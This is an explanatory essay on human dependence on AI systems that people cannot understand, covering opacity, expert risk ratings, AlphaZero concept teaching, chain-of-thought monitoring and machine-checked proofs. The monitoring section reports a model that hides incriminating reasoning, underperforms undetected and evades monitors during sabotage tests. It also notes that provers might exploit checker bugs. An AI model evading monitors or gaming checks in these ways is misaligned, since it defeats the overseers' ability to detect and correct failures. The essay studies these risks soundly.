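# Dependence on AI Systems That Exceed Human Comprehension

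## The problem and the argument behind it

Dependence on AI systems that exceed human comprehension is a problem in AI safety and governance. It arises when people act on the output of a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, and continue until they can no longer manage without it. Comprehension here means being able to explain why a result holds, or why a system produced it, well enough to predict when it would fail. Writers on the subject fear that mistakes will go uncorrected because nobody can notice them, and that control over important decisions will move away from the people who formally hold it. The worry is much older than present-day AI, and most of it had been published by 2000.

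In a hypothetical but realistic case, a health ministry official has to approve a plan for distributing a scarce vaccine among forty districts. An AI system drew up the plan from case reports, hospital records and travel data, and it sends very little vaccine to the district with the most cases. The official's two analysts would need months to work through the same data, and she has no second system to compare with the first. The plan comes with a well-written explanation, but she can't tell whether it describes how the system actually produced the allocation. The previous eleven plans turned out fine, as far as anyone could tell. She is allowed to refuse, but she signs because the staff who used to do allocations by hand have moved to other jobs and a delay would also cause deaths.

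The official might expect the company that built the system to supply the reasons, but in general it cannot. In conventional software a programmer writes each rule, so an engineer can trace an odd result back to the line that caused it. To make a modern AI system, developers set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, feed it examples or let it attempt tasks, and run a procedure that repeatedly nudges the numbers to make the output score better. Nobody chooses the individual values or writes down what they stand for, so the developers can inspect every number and still not know the reason for a particular output. Trade secrecy or a lack of training can also keep the official from learning the reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, describes one consequence: the language models behind today's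 chatbots have capabilities that nobody explicitly programmed or anticipated, and that do not work reliably. It also warns that the reasoning a system displays may not reflect what drove its actions, which is the official's problem with her written explanation.

The official in this story is the overseer, the person charged with judging the system's outputs and stopping or correcting them. The ministry is the authority, the body with the legal right to decide how anyone uses the system. The operators are the people with the access and skill to run, direct or modify it, here perhaps a handful of engineers at a contractor. One person can fill several roles. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, somebody who uses an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) usually has to oversee it too, approving its actions while trying to do their own work. Operators don't necessarily comprehend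 the system either. An engineer may know which setting makes the plan favour rural districts but not why it does.

### Earlier statements of the worry

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. He allowed that they could probably understand the behaviour of any such machine "sooner or later". But a machine that works far faster than its makers may finish its task, and do its damage, long before they understand what it was doing. Human slowness alone may therefore nullify "our effective control of our machines", and he thought this could happen even with a machine no more intelligent than a person.

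Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines gave fixed numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained or the mobility of those left, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also kept a record of past games. It periodically stopped playing, worked out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and resumed with those weights. After ten to twenty hours, Wiener reported, such machines could beat the people who had programmed them. Every part of the procedure was simple, but the designer and operator no longer effectively understood many of the steps by which the machine chose its moves.

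Wiener argued that being able to switch off a machine is not enough to keep it under control. He compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. People who can stop a machine may be in the same condition if they lack the information to know when to stop it. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output can halt production at any moment, but he still goes bankrupt if he learns six months late that his stock is unsaleable. Wiener also drew on slavery, arguing that a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the two do not go together. A clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman owner.

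The obvious reply to the argument from speed is to make the machine wait. In the vaccine case, the machine already waits for the official to sign the plan, but this helps only if she would understand the plan given enough time. Wiener himself doubted that understanding must arrive within any fixed number of years or even generations, and understanding that takes that long is not much more useful to an overseer than none. I think the ataxia comparison has held up better than the emphasis on slowness, because it applies to a machine of any speed.

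Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, added indispensability to the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, an essay on his legacy, quotes his remark that the computer becomes "an indispensable component of any structure" once it is thoroughly integrated with that structure and enmeshed in its vital parts. *The Limits of Computation*, an article that returns to his ideas, says that people introduced many such systems to aid their own judgement, then found they could not do without them even though the systems' workings had outgrown their understanding. Even a slow or mediocre program becomes hard to remove once enough other work depends on it. The problem can also arise without machine learning, since programmers in 1976 mostly wrote their systems rule by rule.

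*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired*, brought the political part of the argument to a wide public. It reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that had troubled Bill Joy when he read it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but said he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

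Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can, and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people let the machines make all the decisions. They hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions bring better results, without ever voting to give up control or having it seized from them. They "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they have no practical choice but to accept those decisions. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second outcome, people keep control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems, and it no longer needs anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, let it dwindle through a falling birth rate, or look after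 it kindly, in which case most people would live like domestic animals.

The first outcome is hard to dismiss because each step toward it is sensible. The official in the vaccine case has good reason to prefer the machine's plan to her analysts' guess. The claim that these are the only two outcomes is less convincing, because it could be that nobody is in control, machines included, and the elite may not understand the systems it commands. The starting assumption is also stronger than necessary, since a ministry can come to depend on a system that is better than its staff at only one task.

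Joy did not develop the passage much further. He read it as a story about unintended consequences in complex systems, like bacteria becoming resistant after doctors overused antibiotics. He was mostly alarmed by robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves and would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that such developments were inevitable and that the answer was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. That may be right, but oversight requires people who can judge what they oversee, and Wiener and Weizenbaum had questioned whether people could do so.

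### The argument in steps

Put together, these strands give an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

1. Some outputs of AI systems exceed what their overseers can check.
2. People come to depend on these outputs, so that they cannot stop using them within a tolerable time and at a tolerable cost.
3. Using the systems weakens the overseers' ability to judge.
4. Authorities are left with nominal control: they may direct or stop a system, but cannot tell when or how to do so.
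5. Effective control, which includes the ability to notice and correct a system's failures, passes to a few skilled operators or to nobody.

Therefore errors and abuse can go unnoticed and uncorrected.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The official might be able to check the plan without understanding it, for instance by comparing deaths in districts that followed earlier plans with deaths in districts that did not. The ministry might pay a few people to keep doing allocations by hand, so that it can realistically refuse the machine's plan. The official's judgement might stay sound if her job gives her regular practice on cases where the right answer later becomes known. The minister never understood the ministry's epidemiologists either, and governments manage experts they cannot follow by asking for second opinions, looking at track records and dismissing people.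 And the skilled operators might be numerous, compete with one another, or answer to a court that can make them explain themselves.

Some of these failures would damage the argument more than others. If using the system does not weaken judgement, the conclusion still holds for outputs that nobody could check from the start, but the problem no longer spreads to outputs a competent person could have checked. If people never become dependent, an authority can stop using the system when it notices a problem, though it still has to notice. Reliable checking would damage the argument most, because an authority with a trustworthy test for bad outputs has much of what it needs for effective control, even if nobody understands how the system works. However, the test only helps while overseers keep applying it, and they may stop if they are tired or out of practice.

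Mitchell and colleagues argue that something like this is already happening with AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission develop what the literature calls approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve. This is relevant to both the premise about checking and the premise about judgement. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own reports, some of them early, so it gives a reason to take the mechanism seriously but doesn't measure how common it is.

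The conclusion is only that errors *can* go unnoticed, which leaves open how many there are. A system that nobody can correct might still make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, so a ministry could reasonably use one for vaccine plans. Using one would be harder to justify where a single undetected error is ruinous or where an operator could gain from tampering. Anyone who wants to base a policy on the argument needs an estimate of the harm from undetected errors and tampering, in addition to the five premises.

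### How experts rate the risk

The nearest thing to a collective estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants rate anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks over the following five years.

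Two of the 24 correspond to parts of the argument. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers trusting or relying on AI systems in ways that lead to emotional or material dependence, or to harm when someone uses AI inappropriately in a critical situation such as a medical emergency. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers handing key decisions to AI systems, which may leave people unable to shape their own lives, "cognitively enfeebled" or feeling disempowered. Neither matches the argument exactly. For example, overreliance includes a lonely person's attachment to a chatbot, which has little to do with an overseer who cannot check a plan.

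Overreliance ranked eighth when the researchers asked all the experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them, but only twentieth out of 24 by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from who answered, since everyone chose top concerns but only experts who claimed relevant knowledge rated the severity of a given risk. They also suggest that experts may have been weighing something the severity scale does not fully capture, which seems plausible for this risk in particular. The scale ran from negligible to catastrophic across ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democratic norms, but it had no entry for a gradual loss of the ability to judge. One panellist wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and the researchers concede that slow social and economic shifts may be harder to picture on such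 a scale than an attack.

Loss of human agency was outside the top five on both lists, but the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies take pragmatic and cost-effective precautions. In a sentence almost the same as one in Kaczynski's passage, an expert who named loss of agency as a top concern expected people to lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them so critically that nobody could "just turn it off".

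The experts were much more alarmed by the concentration of power, which may be the argument's conclusion, than by the reliance that is supposed to lead to it. Concentration of power ranked fourth by severity and second among top concerns, chosen by 23.5% of the panel. The mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was 18% if organisations carry on as they are. The panel could consistently rate concentration of power as far more serious than reliance, because the study defines power centralisation mainly by access to and ownership of powerful systems, and a company can gain power that way whether or not anybody understands its products.

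These figures call for some caution because the panellists were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered, so they may worry more than other experts do. In forecasting research, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records have. The study also asked about each risk separately, so an expert who thinks overreliance matters mainly because it leads to a loss of agency or to concentrated power had to decide which of the three risks to count the harm under.

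## What it means for a system to exceed human comprehension

The official in the vaccine case did not understand what she was signing, but that could mean several things. She may not understand the system, meaning how it generally works and what it would do with different data. She may not understand the reasoning behind this plan, for instance what in the case reports led to so little vaccine for the worst-hit district. Or she may not understand the plan itself, meaning what people are supposed to do and what would happen if they did it.

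Understanding one aspect of an AI system does not guarantee understanding the others. A system might produce a plan as a table of forty rows, one for each district, that anyone can read, even if the system's own engineers cannot explain the number in one of the rows. An analyst who knows little about the system might discover that a hospital in that district had left half its beds out of its records, which would explain that number and nothing else. Sometimes the output itself is hard to understand. A computer program of a million lines is hard to grasp even when people wrote it and can account for every decision in it.

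The official would need different help in each case. A map or a summary could make the plan clearer, and an accurate record of what influenced the allocation would show her the reasoning. But only knowledge of the system would let her predict how it will handle an epidemic unlike the earlier ones. That knowledge is the hardest of the three to get.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it works. In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) examined opacity in software that classifies and ranks, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Burrell distinguished three sources: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale they require.

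Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. The bank keeps its scoring method secret so that competitors can't copy it and applicants can't game it. A court could order the bank to publish the method, but most applicants could not read it. An applicant with money could hire a programmer, who could explain the refusal if the method is a short list of rules. If it is a large trained network, she would see the same numbers that the bank's own engineers cannot interpret. The bank also has a motive to present secrecy as incomprehensibility, because it is more comfortable telling a court that nobody can understand the model than admitting that it would rather not show it.

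*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that most later work starts from. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations were opaque in this stronger sense, because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand the computations.

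Both definitions depend on who the person is, and the weaker one also depends on the time. An engineer may understand a process that is opaque to a minister, and a process that nobody understands today may become clear next year. Humphreys accepted that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute calculation. So it is risky to call a process essentially opaque merely because nobody can follow it yet.

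Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adapts the idea to organisations by asking whether the decision-maker or responsible agent can survey the steps from input to output *in a timely manner*. By this standard, the plan remains opaque to the official if the explanation arrives after the vaccine has gone out. Schliesser holds that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and that it is far from obvious they could always do so afterwards.

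Humphreys's definition has a weakness in that it depends on what counts as an "element" of the computation. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) illustrates this with climate simulations. If an element is something large, such as the state of the simulated climate at a particular time, scientists can examine the few that matter, and the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to know each one. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree seems right. Combined with Humphreys's attention to the person and the time, it lets us ask of any system how hard it would be for a particular overseer to find out, before she has to decide, why a result arose.

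### A calculator, a drug, a company and a chess move

Most people who use a pocket calculator can't explain how its circuits multiply two numbers, so the process is opaque to them under Humphreys's definition. One reader of Schliesser's essay objected, asking whether the idea also covered his refrigerator, his phone and the pasteurisation of his milk. Another reader answered that the user's ignorance is irrelevant, and that the test is whether the relevant experts can trace a failure to its cause. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, since opacity is relative to the responsible agent. The calculator is harmless on any of these views, because engineers know how it works and a user who doubts the answer can do the multiplication on paper.

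Doctors may be justified in prescribing a drug whose mechanism even experts don't know, because they can learn from trials how often it helps and what side effects it has. But without knowing the mechanism, they have little basis for predicting whether the drug will fail or do harm in a patient who differs from everyone in the trials. AI is often compared to such drugs, but the comparison is too favourable to AI in one respect. The molecule in the pill stays the same, whereas a company can change a language model or the software around it, and so change the results, without warning users. An operations researcher raised this point in reply to Schliesser.

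No single person understands everything a large company does, including its chief executive. Schliesser treats this as an old problem of government. Rulers could not be everywhere, so they created bureaucracies, which were also opaque and required auditors and specialists to manage them. He therefore thinks language models intensify a familiar problem rather than create a new kind. D. S. Battistoli, another reader, disagreed, arguing that a sovereign could at least send an auditor afterwards to find out why the bureaucracy had done something, while no auditor can do the same for a language model. Schliesser replied that he did not want to rule out models whose internal steps were easier to audit. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026) makes a similar comparison, pointing out that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and sometimes overturn it. Clerks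 can forget or lie, but each step in a company usually made sense to somebody, and an investigator can ask that person.

A chess engine plays by public rules and outputs a single move that anyone could carry out, yet even a world champion may not understand the reason for it. In one position, White's queen and rooks are positioned to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

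### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

This position comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and then teach them to people. They had some reason to think such ideas existed. When they ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of internal patterns in the two layers they later searched. In one of these layers, the patterns from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the grandmasters' games.

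For any position, the network produces a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which a vector *v* can represent. To find such vectors, they used the fact that AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. They compared the continuation it chose with ones it rated lower, and looked for a vector that satisfied:

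minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's activations *t* moves into the line AlphaZero chose, and *z*⁻ₜ is those in an inferior line. The product *v*·*z* measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the chosen line as in the inferior one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, favours vectors that use few of the activations and so leave out irrelevant information.

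This procedure produces many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and patterns that fit only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder, keeping only concepts whose vectors the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

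Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved 12 or 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but nobody named the concepts or explained them in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

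The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The human experiment had no comparison group, and the later puzzles may have been easier despite the random assignment. The players may also have learned simply to look for strange moves, although the researchers think this is less likely with people who already look for non-obvious ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's preferred move, so the scores measure agreement with the machine. That is reasonable in chess, where the engine is far stronger than any human, but would be a poor measure of understanding in a field where the machine might be wrong.

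Even with these reservations, the result is evidence that ideas opaque to the best human experts need not stay opaque. After studying a dozen or so examples, the champions found it easier to spot moves they had missed at first. It is less clear how much they understood. The researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying, and in one case conceded that it was not obvious exactly what two examples of the same concept had in common. A player who can find the move but cannot explain the idea behind it only partly comprehends it. The filter also removed concepts that were already known or too narrow to be useful, so the 97.6% figure does not measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that humans cannot learn.

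Chess is also an unusually favourable place to try this because it has fixed rules, a reliable measure of strength, and students who have spent their lives on the game. The vaccine official has a deadline and no answers as reliable as AlphaZero's to check against.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Schliesser compares investigating AI failures with investigating air crashes, where engineers reassemble the wreckage and read the flight recorder. He notes that language models have no equivalent of the recorder. The nearest thing is probably the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. A language model generates text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Later reasoning steps can therefore build on earlier ones, so the text can help produce the answer rather than just being an explanation made up afterwards.

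The network performs a large amount of calculation for every piece of text it generates, and the text can still leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer, and *monitorable* if a person or another program reading it can detect misbehaviour. A chain that omits half the considerations behind a fraudulent payment is unfaithful, but a monitor can catch the fraud if the remaining half mentions it.

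Since nobody can read the true causes directly, researchers can test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect. For example, an experimenter can insert a hint into a question. If the hint changes the answer but never appears in the reasoning, the text has left out something that mattered. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) similarly proposes testing whether a second reader can use an AI agent's record of a decision to predict what the agent would do if the circumstances changed. An agent that merges two versions of a program might report that it kept the newer one because the older one still referred to a component that no longer existed. A reviewer can check this explanation, since the agent should have chosen differently if the component had still been there. A record that said only "I kept the newer version" would not support such a prediction. The proposal fits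 the definition of comprehension used here well because it asks for prediction and not just a plausible story, but Lumbroso's examples are illustrations, not controlled experiments.

Reading the chain of thought can be very useful in practice. A reader who replied to Schliesser described testing a safety classifier that let through stories with implied attraction. The reasoning text suggested that the model had detected the attraction but passed the stories because its instructions mentioned only explicit sex. The remedy was to rewrite the instructions. Without the text, she might have concluded that the model could not detect implied attraction.

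Such text can become less useful as models change. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) describes a mid-2025 paper, co-authored by several OpenAI researchers among others, that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release stated that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), calls the decrease "substantial".

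According to the system card passages in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), OpenAI tested how much incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour appeared in its chain of thought. In non-adversarial tests, OpenAI did nothing to alter the signals the model gave to monitors, while in adversarial tests it directly encouraged the model to evade them. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial settings, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

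OpenAI qualified these findings. It had seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and inferred that evasion might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The most worrying results came mainly from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI judged Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring if the flags were based on the model's actions, but less so to the extent that they were based on its written reasoning, because a less revealing chain of thought would also lower the count. OpenAI was assessing its own product, though it did report a result that was unwelcome to it.

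Design choices can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped Transformers", networks that run their internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the work can happen before any text appears. The experts it cites feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to humans, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Opacity can therefore also increase over time, since engineers who could read much of one model's reasoning may be able to read less of the next one's.

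### Looking inside the network

OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. One candidate is *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what a network represents and how it computes its outputs by studying its internal numbers rather than what the model writes.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations AlphaZero developed during training, even though the system had never seen a human game. Researchers often look for such concepts with a *linear probe*. They take positions in which they know whether a concept, such as a threat to the queen, is present, and test whether a weighted sum of the network's activations can predict it. If it can, the network contains information about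 the concept in an accessible form.

A successful probe does not by itself establish that the network uses this information to choose a move. To establish that, researchers need to intervene or find another way to test what the concept does. Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for. Schut and colleagues criticise most existing work for this reason, arguing that it tries to force everything a machine has learned into the knowledge it shares with humans. Their own method does not start from human labels, but it assumes that concepts correspond to directions, and they acknowledge that it may miss concepts that the network represents in other ways. They suggest that the framework could extend to other systems but did not try it on any. AlphaZero is easier to study this way than a language model writing a vaccine plan, because its search produces ranked alternatives to compare.

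For an overseer, the biggest gap in interpretability is the difficulty of showing that a fault is absent. Researchers who find a representation of hospital capacity that influences the vaccine plan have learned something about the plan. They learn much less from finding no sign that the system favours the contractor's home district, because their method may have missed the preference. Interpretability can therefore give an overseer useful partial explanations well before it can give her a complete one, but she would need a nearly complete one to rule out a hidden fault by inspection alone.

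### Too hard, too long or too fast

Humphreys described simulations as "so fast and so complex" that people could not follow them. Speed and complexity are different obstacles. A process may run too quickly for an overseer to examine, as Wiener feared. It may have too many steps to follow, even if each one is easy. Or understanding why it produced its result may require an idea that the overseer lacks.

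One way to tell these apart is to imagine giving the overseer more time and more colleagues. Lumbroso mentions coding agents that ask a person to approve a command whose consequences the person can't realistically assess in the time available. A competent programmer with an hour might easily assess the same command. The two analysts in the vaccine case could work through the data in months, so much of their difficulty is length, and a larger staff would reduce it. The same is true of the volume of code that AI systems now write. Sometimes a machine can do the checking, as when a small program verifies every step of a proof.

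The grandmasters could analyse the first set of puzzles in depth, but they found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of them. Examples of the ideas they had missed seem to have helped them when careful thought had not.

The boundary is not always sharp, because length alone can make a calculation hard to understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of computer tape, and someone who read all of it would still not know how to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Checking every step establishes that the calculation is correct, but understanding the result takes concepts that group the steps into something a person can think about. This is why Beisbart considers the number of computations to be only part of what makes simulations opaque. A good concept can also turn a calculation that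 nobody could read into an explanation of a few sentences.

Whether some machine concepts are too hard for any human to learn is an open question. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2021) treats deep learning as computation no longer constrained by human modes of representation. If so, it would be unsurprising if some of its results had no human equivalent. The chess study cannot settle the question. The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts, but with only about four test puzzles per concept, one unlucky answer could decide the result, and a better teacher might have succeeded. The official's case does not depend on the answer, because she has to decide before the vaccine expires. An idea that would take her a year to learn is out of reach for this plan, even if her successor learns it at school.

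## Checking a result that nobody understands

An overseer who can't learn a machine's idea in time may still be able to check its answer. For example, suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 23,843. Someone who tries dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) needs thirty divisions to reach 113, the first that works. Checking the answer, 113 × 211, takes one multiplication. The gap grows rapidly with the size of the number. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a human lifetime. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difficulty.

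Multiplying the factors shows whether they are correct, whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an unreliable machine. The person checking can verify the answer without learning how anyone found it. The first premise of the argument concerns outputs that overseers can't check, but some outputs they can't understand are still easy to check.

Some claims are harder to check than others. If someone claims that a number is prime, there are no factors to multiply. Mathematicians had to prove theorems about primes before they could devise short certificates for that claim. The official in the vaccine case can add up forty rows to confirm that the plan stays within the ministry's supply of doses, but addition can't confirm that no other plan would save more lives.

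### A proof in 17 million lines

The clearest cases of checking without understanding come from the mathematics of autumn 2026. Each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so in principle a person can check a proof without having thought of any of its ideas. In practice, mathematicians leave out steps they expect colleagues to fill in, and only a specialist can follow the result. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author has to supply enough detail for a small program called the kernel to test every step. Using the kernel to check proofs written by AI is not circular because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, the kernel is old-fashioned software that applies logical rules literally and has little in common with the statistical models that now write proofs.

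On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is one half. If he was right, the usual estimate of the number of primes below a given number is about as accurate as it could be.

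Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began work in earnest on 6 October and made the decisive breakthrough on 15 November. He set the direction of the research, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end, and he acknowledged that the proof used methods outside his field that he did not fully understand. So probably nobody understood all of the proof when it was published.

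The developers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, nevertheless certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence that the proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran two independent checking programs on it, HeadTopics reports. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and the other in just over three. Compiling the original code took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, but that is still short compared with six weeks of research on a problem that had been open for 167 years.

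Alpöge had also said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said this was a joke and apologised for the confusion. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him on the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". In December The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave the page count as fact. The joke doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it shows that Lean checks only the theorem, and that readers have to judge the announcement's other claims as they would any other claims.

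### The four tests

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post that gave four criteria for judging AI-written Lean proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities applied these criteria and reported how the Riemann proof met each one.

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib contains a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully.
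2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the whole library without errors, and they all obtained the same raw proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers copied the statement into a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found that they were the same.
4. **Independent checkers accept the proof.** Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

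Each test rules out a different way of being fooled. Code that doesn't compile establishes nothing, and large proofs can be hard to compile. Claude had earlier written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says took 11 days and runs to 13 million lines. When Buzzard tried to compile that proof, his machine ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about it. The company then gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code in a sandbox, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files.

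The comparison in the third test is necessary because a library may contain a valid proof of some other theorem. The fourth test guards against errors in the checking software. Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through, and an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find and exploit such a bug. A bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in another that different people wrote in a different language. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have a mathematical guarantee that no false proof can pass, as long as one accepts set theory. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert export, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

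Outsiders repeated the checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes his in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled all 175,187 files and used a second kernel to check the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend, without finding an error. He also listed the axioms, the statements the proof assumes without proof, and found only Lean's three standard ones.

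The list of axioms matters because an author can assume a hard result instead of proving it. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to further zeta functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the code passed an independent check but relied on three extra axioms, which the company had disclosed. These axioms stand for theorems from the literature, and somebody still had to confirm that they match those theorems, so the extension rested partly on trust.

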